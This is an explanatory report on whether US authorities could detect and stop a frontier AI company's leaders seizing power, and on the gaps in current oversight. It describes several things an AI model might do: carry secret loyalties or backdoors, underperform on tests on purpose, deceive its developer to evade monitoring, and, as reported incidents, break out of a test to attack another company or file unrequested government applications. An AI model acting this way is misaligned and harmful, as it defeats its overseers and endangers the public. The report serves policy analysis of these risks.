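# Whether governments would detect and stop a frontier AI company trying to seize power

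## What is meant by a company seizing power, and what a state must do to stop it

A frontier AI company, or lab, develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. There are only a few, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and most of the leading ones are in the United States. People use their models to write software, do research and carry out long computer tasks, and their customers include governments and armed forces. Some researchers argue that if the models keep improving, the people who run such a company could use them to take control of a state.

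The worry that an AI company could seize power is about as old as the companies. *The Enlightened Absolutists* (Free Systems, 2026) recounts that in 2017 two of OpenAI's founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote to a third, Elon Musk, to argue against a structure under which he could "become a dictator" if he chose to. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, thought it plausible that the head of an AI company would have the power to "literally coup the US government". His line is quoted in the comments on the LessWrong post *AI labs wouldn't be convicted of treason or sedition*. The post starts from the question of whether the government would stop such a company, and examines whether American law forbids a company to acquire abilities of that sort.

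### Power grabs and AI-enabled coups

A power grab is an attempt by a company's leaders or staff to gain control over a state without authority from law or elections. An AI-enabled coup is the seizure of state power by a small group that relies on AI systems for work that used to need many cooperating people. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) give the fullest account of how such a coup might happen. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects are the most likely to attempt one.

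Davidson describes the two older kinds of coup in episode 46 of AXRP (2025), a podcast on AI safety research. In a military coup, a senior general sends battalions to occupy important buildings and declares victory over the radio, and people believe him because nobody seems to resist. In an executive coup, a lawful head of state dismantles the checks on his own power. A company's chief executive starts with neither battalions nor public office, so he would have to obtain force some other way or manage without it.

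Davidson and colleagues describe several ways he might do that. His company could sell the armed forces AI systems that secretly obey him. He could also use AI with superhuman hacking skills to disable some of the military's autonomous weapons and take over others. Both depend on the military already using fully autonomous weapons widely. Otherwise, he could quickly build his own arsenal in AI-run factories. In one of their scenarios, a company automates its own research, then most other work, and raises trillions of dollars. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive has his robots manufacture a swarm of tiny drones, which he uses to attack military and government leaders.

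It is not always clear what counts as seizing power. Davidson and colleagues mention, but set aside, a scenario in which a company keeps a monopoly on advanced AI, grows faster than the rest of the country and buys control of most of the country's resources, perhaps without breaking any law. In the scenarios they find most plausible, the person who eventually tries to seize power at first wants much less of it.

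### Why a plotter might need fewer people

Three risk factors underlie all these routes. The first is what Davidson and colleagues call singular loyalty, in which AI systems replace human staff and openly obey one person or a small group. Ordinary management decisions could produce it. In their example, engineers want to give an AI system ethical limits beyond the law, management objects that this would hurt productivity, and the company ends up with a system that will carry out any legal instruction.

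An AI model has a secret loyalty if it has been trained to covertly serve a particular person or group while appearing to work for its users. Researchers have already built demonstration models that hide their aims until they have a chance to act on them. In April 2025 Davidson and colleagues judged such deception basic and easy to discover, and thought an insider would find it very hard to slip a secret loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed. They expect that to change once AI systems do most of the research. A chief executive could then have the company's AI workforce build the loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to the one after. Detection may also improve. Testers can observe a model's behaviour on a vast range of inputs, study its internal activity or search its training data, but only if the company gives them access and their tools are good enough.

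The third factor is exclusive access, where a few people can use AI for weapons design, hacking, strategy or persuasion at a level nobody else can match. Rising costs make this more likely. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest training run would cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027, which few organisations can afford. Inside a company, executives could demand unrestricted and unmonitored use for themselves, and once AI does the research, fewer employees need the strongest models.

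Part of the argument is that AI could give a company a very large workforce. Davidson and colleagues use an estimate that the largest AI company will have computing power of about 10²³ operations per second by 2030. Estimates for one human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computation as efficiently as a brain does, the company would have the equivalent of between one million and ten billion human workers, able to work around the clock. The range is wide and depends heavily on the efficiency assumption, but even its low end exceeds the number of people any AI company employs.

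Some past coups needed few active participants. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. These coups worked because the rest of the army did not intervene. Even after a successful coup, the new rulers still need people to run the ministries, collect taxes and guard the prisons. Soldiers in mature democracies rarely attempt coups because they are loyal to the institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too.

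States have long relied, mostly without having to think about it, on plotters needing other people's help. Those people can refuse, as senior US Justice Department officials did in 1973 when President Nixon wanted to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. They can also tell the police, a journalist or a member of Congress. If AI systems do the engineering, the planning and eventually the fighting, fewer people will be in a position to refuse or report the plot. Davidson and colleagues say this depends on AI far more capable than the models of April 2025. Until robots can do the physical work too, a company still needs electricians, chip suppliers and security guards.

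### The six steps

For a government to stop a power grab, its officials have to get through six steps.

1. They must see what goes on inside the company: what its newest models can do, who directs them and what the computing power goes to. Much of this concerns internal deployment, the company's use of its own models inside the company, often before or without any public release. Davidson and colleagues point out that a leader with a secretly loyal model could order it to underperform on tests, so that outsiders would measure something weaker than what he has.

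2. They must recognise a plot. A firm that raises huge sums, lobbies hard and buys factories is doing what ambitious firms do, and the same facts may fit an innocent explanation until quite late.

3. Someone with authority must decide to act. The warning has to travel from whoever noticed it to the few people who can order a response, in the end the president, while the evidence is thin and the company is offering its own version of events.

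4. The law must give them the power. Davidson and colleagues note that a monopoly is legal in the United States if the firm does nothing anticompetitive, that antitrust suits often drag on for years, and that lawmakers seldom design powers with a single company in mind.

5. Officials must be willing to use the power they have. This differs from deciding that something ought to be done, because the cost now falls on them. An agency may run on the company's software, or the White House may fear losing ground to China. Scott Kupor, a senior official on the White House's AI task force, voiced the second concern in October 2026, speaking of AI development in general. There was "no magical kill switch", he said, that would also stop adversaries, as MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports.

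6. They need the physical means, in time. That could involve arresting people, shutting down data centres and securing every copy of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with a copy and enough chips can run. The deadline is the point of no return, after which the state can no longer undo what the company has done.

A failure at any one of the six steps is enough for the company to seize power. Suppose, for illustration, that the state has a 90 per cent chance of completing each step once it has completed the earlier ones. Its chance of completing all six is then 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent. At 80 per cent a step, it falls to about 26 per cent. The real odds may be better because officials who miss one warning may get another, but a later warning helps only if there is still time to act on it. *Will there be an AI hegemon*, an essay on LessWrong, argues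 that an actor wins if it passes a self-sustaining threshold of power before those it threatens can recognise the danger, coordinate and retaliate. On that account, a transition to superhuman AI that took ten years would be much less likely to produce a winner than a quick one.

The steps also fail together. A state that depends on a company may be less willing to act against it and so act more slowly, but it may also detect less and decide later. If one company is far ahead of its rivals, it may be the only organisation with the expertise to check its own models. If officials use those models for analysis, models secretly loyal to the company would let it shape the advice behind official decisions. Davidson and colleagues imagine a coup in which nearly all officers consult the same AI adviser. Plotters hack the adviser, and it tells all the officers at once that the coup has broad support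 and is already over.

### The American bodies that would have to act

In the United States the work would fall to several institutions, none of which has the whole job.

- The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates federal crimes, including conspiracies against the government, and hunts foreign spies inside the country.
- The intelligence agencies, such as the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency, gather information mainly about foreign governments and foreigners, and the law limits what they may collect on Americans.
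- The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, commands the armed forces and buys AI from the companies.
- The Commerce Department controls exports of advanced chips and houses the government's office for testing AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair competition and deceptive business practices, and can compel companies to hand over documents.
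- Congress writes the laws, controls the money and can summon executives to testify.
- The courts issue warrants, try the accused and can block a government action that a company challenges.

Since October 2026 a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has been responsible for coordinating AI policy among the agencies. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the vice chairs are the FTC's chairman, a senior Pentagon official and Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office, and the group has 120 days to report to the president. Clayton says Americans want to know that the government is "the cop on the beat", but according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), the task force is still considering whether to require AI developers to report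 incidents. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objects that the effort lacks a durable strategy authorised by Congress.

### Two opposed expectations

Many people find the scenario far-fetched because they think the state would win. Ben Thompson argues in *Anthropic and Alignment*, published in his newsletter Stratechery, that only nation states matter in the end, since they can project force. He was writing about a quarrel in early 2026 between the Defense Department and Anthropic over military use of its model Claude. In a passage quoted by the technology blogger Gruber (2026), he adds that the US would have every incentive to destroy a private company that dictated terms to its military. By this reasoning, the more powerful the AI, the stronger the state's motive to step in early. Others point out that the government has already begun to intervene. Cheng and Katzke (2024), in *Soft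 Nationalization*, predicted that national security worries would lead Washington to take control of frontier AI piece by piece. Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, a think tank, lists what followed in 2026: the Anthropic quarrel, federal limits on access to two of that company's models, and a rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 under government supervision. Even Davidson and colleagues accept that, with the technology of 2025, the authorities would notice anyone raising a private army and shut it down long before it could challenge a national military.

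The opposite expectation is that the state is strong enough but acts too late. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments' ability to restrain dangerous AI, whoever is behind it, may be slipping away, and that people understand AI development too poorly to know in advance where the point of no return lies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries in an essay on AI policy that the first policy measures are at least a year behind the technology. In the Forethought scenarios, the delay comes from ordinary procedure. An antitrust case takes years and a new law can too, and a determined executive can stall both and hide assets in subsidiaries while his models improve. Barnett advises governments to be cautious and build the capacity to restrain AI now, while doing so requires relatively little.

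## What the US government can see inside frontier AI companies

The US government has no general right to inspect frontier AI companies. No federal law requires developers to tell it about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and bills that would do so have stalled in Congress, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary on American and Chinese AI oversight in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. Officials rely on voluntary agreements, a few state laws, published accounts and, when an agency opens an investigation, demands for records. Most of this information passes through the company's managers, which may do little harm when the danger is an accident they also want to avoid, as they usually do, but is a serious weakness when the managers themselves are the danger.

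A plot by a company's leaders could leave traces in at least seven places. The table shows what an American authority could see in each place as of December 2026, and whether the company would break a law by keeping quiet.

| Possible trace | What an authority can see | How soon | Binding on the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and electricity | Size and location of large data centres, but not what the chips are doing | Usually months before a site opens | Permits are; there is no duty to report use |
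| Capabilities before release | Models that the company hands over for testing | Up to 30 days before release under the federal framework | No |
| Internal deployment | In California, a summary of the company's own risk assessment | About every three months | Yes in California; no federal duty |
| Changes to training | Nothing as a matter of routine | After the fact, if an investigator asks | Only under a legal demand or warrant |
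| Security incidents | Company reports, complaints from victims, findings by outside researchers | 15 days in California; often weeks or months elsewhere | Under state law, above a high threshold |
| Money flows | Accounts of listed companies | Every quarter | Yes, for listed companies |
| Leaders' intentions | Nothing, unless an insider talks or investigators obtain messages or testimony | Unpredictable | Only under a legal demand or warrant |

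### Chips, electricity and money

Large data centres are hard to hide. A site that uses as much electricity as a city needs a grid connection or its own generators, and local or state officials usually have to approve these, so they hear of the site well before the chips arrive. But they mainly learn its size. From outside, a building full of chips training the next chatbot looks the same as one running thousands of copies of a hacking model for the chief executive. Only the company and its cloud provider have the records needed to tell the two apart. A 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act to require companies to report their largest training runs and computing clusters to the Commerce Department, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

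Money is easier to follow once a company sells shares to the public. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026. The blogger Zvi, in *AI #195*, marked the day of the share sale in November. A listed company must publish accounts every quarter, and executives who lie in them risk prosecution for fraud. The accounts would show a large new robotics division and give the company's own explanation of its purpose. Money is harder to follow in a research lab inside a bigger group, such as Google DeepMind, because its parent, Alphabet, reports for the whole group.

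The FTC has also looked at the money, with a 2024 study of partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers, including Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The aim was to find out how such deals affect competition (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). Staff on such an inquiry could well notice a company buying up a large part of the economy, but they would be asking about market power and would have no particular reason to think of a coup.

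### Testing before release

The government's testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the centre in August 2024. It has since renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported, and in May 2026 it signed further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Under these newer agreements, its staff can test a model before and after its public release. Developers may also supply versions with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Testers can learn more from these versions, because when a model refuses a dangerous request, they can't see how well it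 could have carried it out.

CAISI still depends on what the companies choose to offer, and it has few staff to examine what it gets. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Delo puts it at $15 million, which is still tiny compared with the resources of the companies it tests. The centre has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its findings. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of the president's offices. Critics fear that officials there could tone down findings to please the industry, while others hope the connection will bring the centre more money and influence. If the centre found signs of a plot, this arrangement would get a warning to the president's staff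 faster, but if they ignored it, Congress would have no published finding to ask about.

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created another route. The cybersecurity order sets up a partnership in which the government, AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure look for software vulnerabilities. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) stresses that the order encourages early access to models without requiring it, and expressly disclaims any licensing or preclearance regime. Tom's Hardware reported that an early unsigned draft would have made vetting of models compulsory.

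Under the final text of the executive order, a developer can ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). If the model is covered, the developer can give officials access to it for up to 30 days before the planned release. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, notes that the record is classified, and that the order doesn't define a standard for the decision or set a deadline for the government's reply.

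The detailed framework followed in August. Officials presented it to the leading companies at the White House but have not published it, so what outsiders know comes from leaks. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that it covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told her that officials had defined neither phrase. The framework appears to exclude models whose weights anyone can download. Officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch as possible rather than early checkpoints, which are copies saved partway through training. Testing models near launch is a sensible way to find out what the public is about to receive, but a poor way to learn what a company could already do months earlier.

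### Internal deployment

CAISI's agreements and the executive order both centre on a model's release, so they largely miss internal deployment, the period that matters most in Davidson and colleagues' scenarios. Nolan notes that AI governance researchers have criticised many earlier proposals for the same omission. An unreleased OpenAI model was also involved in the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test.

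The August framework addresses internal use only during the 30-day review. According to the reports Nolan cites, the developer must keep the submitted model in a high-security environment with detailed logs of access, and its own employees get only limited use of it. But the company decides when the review begins, and by then its leaders may have had the model for most of a year.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, goes further. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from using their own models internally, such as a model getting round human oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment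 of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53's reporting requirement is the closest thing in the United States to a binding rule that gives government a view of internal deployment, but the view is limited. The company makes the assessment and sends the state a summary. The law does not give California officials a right to enter the company and test the model themselves.

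SB 53 also requires reports of "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state may pass these reports to the federal government. The short list of incidents includes theft of model weights and loss of control of a model, but only if someone dies or is hurt. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said the Hugging Face breach, in which hundreds of AI agents attacked another company, did not meet the threshold. Quiet misuse by executives is therefore unlikely to meet it either.

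New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's law closely, including the rules on internal use, but it sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois lawmakers have also taken up the subject in SB 315.

### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House accord. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the companies agreed to work with independent auditors who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, and to try to stop their tools from hacking into systems in unintended ways. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Delo notes that it does not require companies to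 notify regulators and sets no reporting deadline.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed on 3 December to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date. That committee could matter a good deal, since directors can usually dismiss a chief executive. But each company hires its own auditor, and the accord is concerned with models that depart from their designers' wishes, not models that help their designers do something like break into the Pentagon.

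The Super Intelligence Force has a wider remit, but it is not a regulator. It met on 15 October and adopted its charter. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) treats that as the start of the 120 days, which would put the deadline in mid-February 2027. The force also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists "model control and accountability" as one of the report's three subjects, so the report could in principle cover who controls a model as well as whether anyone does. The meeting also set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. A White House account cited by Stan mentioned no discussion of new laws or rules.

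Most of the task force's work so far has concerned incidents. In early October Anthropic revealed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's live website, the first of them in May. The task force responded that companies had a national security duty to report and remedy such incidents. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, drawing on Axios, notes that nobody had explained how the government would check compliance or what would happen to a company that didn't report. The task force assigned Emil Michael, a defence official and one of its vice chairs, to design a reporting system. On 12 November he was still describing progress on the standards, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

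On 16 October, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published the most detailed document to come out in this period, a set of ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices centre on the "control incident", which occurs when an AI agent takes significant *uninstructed* actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. The term excludes actions that the operator told the agent to take. It also excludes actions that stem from an intentionally backdoored model, one trained to behave differently on a hidden signal, because the agencies treat those actions as instructed.

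The agencies had good reason to draw the line there. They wanted to separate an agent that misbehaves on its own from one that an attacker has hijacked, and existing cybersecurity rules already cover attackers. But the secret loyalty that a plotting executive would build is a kind of backdoor, so the best-developed federal definition of an AI incident excludes it.

### The FTC's demands for records

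The FTC has begun to use its power to compel documents. In October 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, for material on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each demand is more than 50 pages long, and the agency also intends to question senior executives under oath, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. If a company refuses, the FTC can ask a federal court to order compliance. Executives who lie under oath risk a perjury charge, which they would not risk in a voluntary, unsworn meeting.

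The FTC's purpose limits what these demands can reveal. It is investigating whether the companies misled or endangered consumers, and whether they took reasonable precautions against unpredictable models. Internal messages about a plot to seize power might turn up, but only if a demand's wording happened to cover them. The demands also concern past incidents. The FTC opened its inquiry in the summer and sent the demands in the autumn, by which time the companies had disclosed most of the incidents.

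### A chief executive misuses an unreleased model

Suppose a company finishes training a model in January that is far better than any rival's at hacking and persuasion, and plans to release it in October. The chief executive gives himself and three aides a copy with no restrictions and no logs. They use it to break into a defence contractor and to plan how to win over or discredit certain officials. He also has a small team train a secret loyalty into the next model.

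Under the executive order, the government would see the model in September at the earliest, eight months later, and only if the company volunteered it. The reviewers would mainly assess its ability to carry out cyberattacks. They might well find that it was extraordinarily good at them, but their tests would not show who had been using it since January. CAISI might get a copy sooner, but the company would choose which copy to send.

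The task force would probably not receive a report either. The executive ordered the break-in, so the agent did what its operator wanted, and the October definition would not count that as a control incident. California's SB 53 has a similar gap. It counts a cyberattack towards "catastrophic risk" when the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, but here four humans oversee the model closely. The company would send the state two or three summaries on internal use before October, but an honest risk team might write them without knowing about the private copy.

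Outsiders could still catch the executive. The contractor might notice the intrusion, as Hugging Face did, and call the FBI. GovAI observes that the public learned of the recent incidents from the companies, from the firms their agents breached, from independent researchers and from government testers. The executive controls only the first of these. A plot that involves breaking into other people's computers therefore runs a real risk of discovery, although investigators would first have to trace the attack to the company and then establish that it was deliberate. Outsiders would not see planning and training that stayed inside the company.

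The government can also learn what is happening inside a company from its staff. Anyone can report a crime to the FBI, and SB 53 protects employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic risks if their job is to assess or manage safety incidents. The engineers who built the secret loyalty might therefore not qualify.

Someone with a tip could now take it to the Justice Department's own AI task force, announced on 5 November. Its members come from the FBI and the department's National Security Division. Its mandate includes misuse of AI by "individual or corporate actors" engaged in unlawful conduct, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. That wording would cover a chief executive. However, the memorandum behind the task force is mostly about protecting America's lead in AI, and the task force has also taken over the work of a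 group the department formed in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws in court.

Without a tip, investigators would have little ground for listening in on a company's leaders, because a wiretap requires a judge's order and evidence that a crime is probable. In October 2026 the FBI dealt with a listening device hidden behind a television in an executive conference room at OpenAI, but its role was to protect the room's privacy. It had arrested an employee on a charge of planting the device.

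### Less reliance on the leaders' word

Several proposals would make reporting compulsory. When Trump signed the executive order, Brad Carson, a former congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called on Congress to make its protections mandatory (Roll Call, *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, 2026). The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight of frontier AI in a federal framework under civilian leadership. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, told Fortune that this work should happen where people can see and question it, not disappear into the national security apparatus. Jay Clayton, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force, has cited the visa applications as a reason to consider mandatory incident reporting, MeriTalk reported.

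A duty to report would influence a plotter's subordinates more than the plotter himself. He is already risking prison, so a fine for failing to file a form will not stop him. But a compliance officer or lawyer who has to sign the form would break the law by going along with him, and some would refuse. For the duty to cover his plot, officials would have to widen the definition of an incident to include instructed misuse by the company's own people. They would also have to tie reporting to a model's capabilities or the computing power used to train it, so that the duty begins when training ends rather than at release.

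Registration would help less. New York's act requires large developers to register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Washington could use a federal register to learn which companies to watch and whom to call, but not what those companies do with their models. If the register also listed each large model once it was trained, whether or not the company meant to sell it, there would at least be a record that a private model existed.

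GovAI also complains that current regimes do not reliably lead to independent investigations. The inquiries after the Hugging Face attack were voluntary and limited in scope. Investigators with a legal right to the logs could check a company's account against its records. The October practices go a small way toward this by singling out "unmonitored inference", which means running a model without recording what it does, as a channel for companies to control. If every run of a powerful model left a record that the chief executive could not delete, he would find it much harder to keep a private copy secret. But the practices are voluntary, and they let the company's leadership decide when the safeguards are good enough to start or resume work.

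Some officials would prefer to encourage reporting by promising leniency. Accounts of what the Super Intelligence Force recommended on 12 November differ. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, reports that the force asked agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report them. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies whose defences an AI attack has overwhelmed. CNA's report of the same meeting, which mentions operators of critical infrastructure, fits Geller's version better. Under either version, leniency makes sense for accidents because it removes a reason to hide them. It gives no incentive to an executive who needs secrecy for his own reasons, though extending relief to employees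 who report him might encourage them to do so.

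## Security clearances, embedded officials and outside evaluators

An employee may tip off the FBI voluntarily, but a state can also arrange to have people inside a company whose duty is to report. In the United States, companies that do classified work must let officials vet some of their staff and inspect some of their premises. Since the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have also admitted outside evaluators, who are not public officials.

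### Personal and facility clearances

A personal security clearance is the government's decision that someone may see classified information up to a certain level, such as Secret or Top Secret. An employer with classified work must sponsor the applicant. He fills in a long questionnaire about his foreign contacts, debts, drug use and criminal record, and investigators check the answers. Officials weigh the findings against thirteen guidelines, the first of which is allegiance to the United States. Supporting sedition, or associating with people who attempt it, counts against an applicant.

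The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does most of this vetting. It used to reinvestigate people every five or ten years but now relies on continuous vetting, which means automated checks of criminal records, terrorism databases, credit reports, suspicious financial transactions, foreign travel and public records. These checks are good at finding a cleared engineer with gambling debts, but a chief executive who is planning a power grab may well have no financial problems. The checks also do not cover what cleared people write in messages at work or ask an AI model to do.

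Cleared people must report their own foreign travel and many of their foreign contacts. They must also report crimes by other cleared people and any other conduct that raises doubts about whether those people should keep their access. These reports normally go to the facility security officer, a company employee who passes them to DCSA.

A facility clearance is the government's finding that a company may hold classified information. DCSA first examines who owns the company and whether foreigners could influence it. It also requires clearances for the company's most senior manager, the chair of the board, the facility security officer and the head of the insider-threat programme. Directors who don't need access can formally exclude themselves from it, and so can a parent company if a subsidiary does the classified work.

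After that, the company must report changes in its ownership and leadership to DCSA. It must also send the FBI a written report of any possible "espionage, sabotage, terrorism, or subversive activities" at any of its locations, not only where classified work happens. Of the federal rules that apply to AI companies, this one comes closest to a duty to report a plot. But the company has to report itself, so the rule would work only if its security officer was willing to bypass his own superiors.

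DCSA inspectors periodically review cleared sites. They can interview cleared staff, and they check how the company stores documents, controls access and runs its classified computers. Their job is to protect classified information, so they have no reason, and probably no authority, to examine a training cluster that holds only the company's own secrets.

Frontier companies do not publish how many cleared people they employ. These people probably include engineers who install models on classified networks, staff who support defence customers, and some executives. Most research staff probably have no clearance, and many could not easily get one because they are foreign citizens. Model weights are commercial secrets unless the government classifies them. A defence contract does little to change this. The limits in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) apply to the customer,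 which may not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans and needs a new agreement before agencies such as the NSA can use it.

Even when clearance rules apply to a company's leader, officials may hesitate to enforce them. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and founded the AI company xAI, was working in the White House in January 2025, a month after the New York Times reported that he faced at least three federal reviews over whether he had failed to report details of his meetings with foreign leaders.

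### What a cleared employee could do

Suppose an engineer with a security clearance maintains his company's AI models for the Pentagon and finds that one of them is copying officers' questions to an account the chief executive controls. He has several options and doesn't have to take them in order.

1. He writes down what he saw and when, and leaves classified files where they are. Copying them to a private device would be a crime, and would give the company a good reason to dismiss him.
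2. He tells the facility security officer, who has to pass the report on. The officer may also tell the chief executive.
3. If he doesn't trust the officer, he contacts DCSA directly or calls the Defense Department's hotline, which its inspector general runs. Contractors have to tell their staff about such hotlines.
4. He goes to the FBI, whose cleared agents can hear the classified details. The engineer does not need his employer's permission.
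5. He approaches members of Congress, ideally on the intelligence or armed services committees. They can demand answers from the agencies, but cannot arrest anyone.

Several laws would protect him. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2013 protects employees of federal contractors who tell an inspector general, law enforcement or Congress about lawbreaking related to a contract, or about a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. The engineer's case fits because the Pentagon bought the model. The act fits less well when researchers build a secret loyalty into an unreleased model, because there may be no contract and the danger may still look speculative. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests protecting any employee who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. The paper is about a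 government-run project, but the wording would help in a private company too.

Uncleared researchers have some protection as well. California law protects any employee who reports to the authorities what he reasonably believes is a crime, which partly makes up for SB 53's lack of protection for engineers outside the safety teams. Federal trade-secret law lets a person disclose company secrets in confidence to an official to report a suspected crime. It is also a federal crime to retaliate against someone for giving law enforcement truthful information about a federal offence. SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for safety staff and to brief officers and directors on the reports, but the company need not brief an officer on a report that accuses him.

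Most of these remedies come after an investigation or a lawsuit, while the employee can lose his job and his access the same day. The company could also file an adverse report about him with DCSA. A 2012 presidential directive forbids officials from using clearances to retaliate, but he may be locked out while he appeals.

Recent events at OpenAI have probably made its staff more cautious. NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* reports that current and former employees published an open letter in June 2024 about the industry's lack of whistleblower protections. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, two of whom had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, the non-profit evaluator that examined the attack. He says OpenAI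 told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, and The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his reply that talking to METR was his job.

OpenAI denies that it fired three safety researchers because of their safety concerns. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company's investigation found they had broken clear policies on sensitive information. Outsiders can't settle who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the researchers say the dismissals have had a chilling effect on their former colleagues. That effect does not depend on whether OpenAI's explanation is true, because employees who suspect their chief executive may stay quiet if they think they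 could be fired too.

### The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Dario Amodei promised on 12 September 2026 to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. Six days later, Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as a partner, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the company expects embedded evaluators to watch models during training, speak directly to staff and verify that it keeps its safety commitments. It also concedes that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report.

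According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it but thinks pooled or government funding would be better. The two companies also have a joint business group, so Accenture is a commercial partner of the company it evaluates. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued against this kind of tie.

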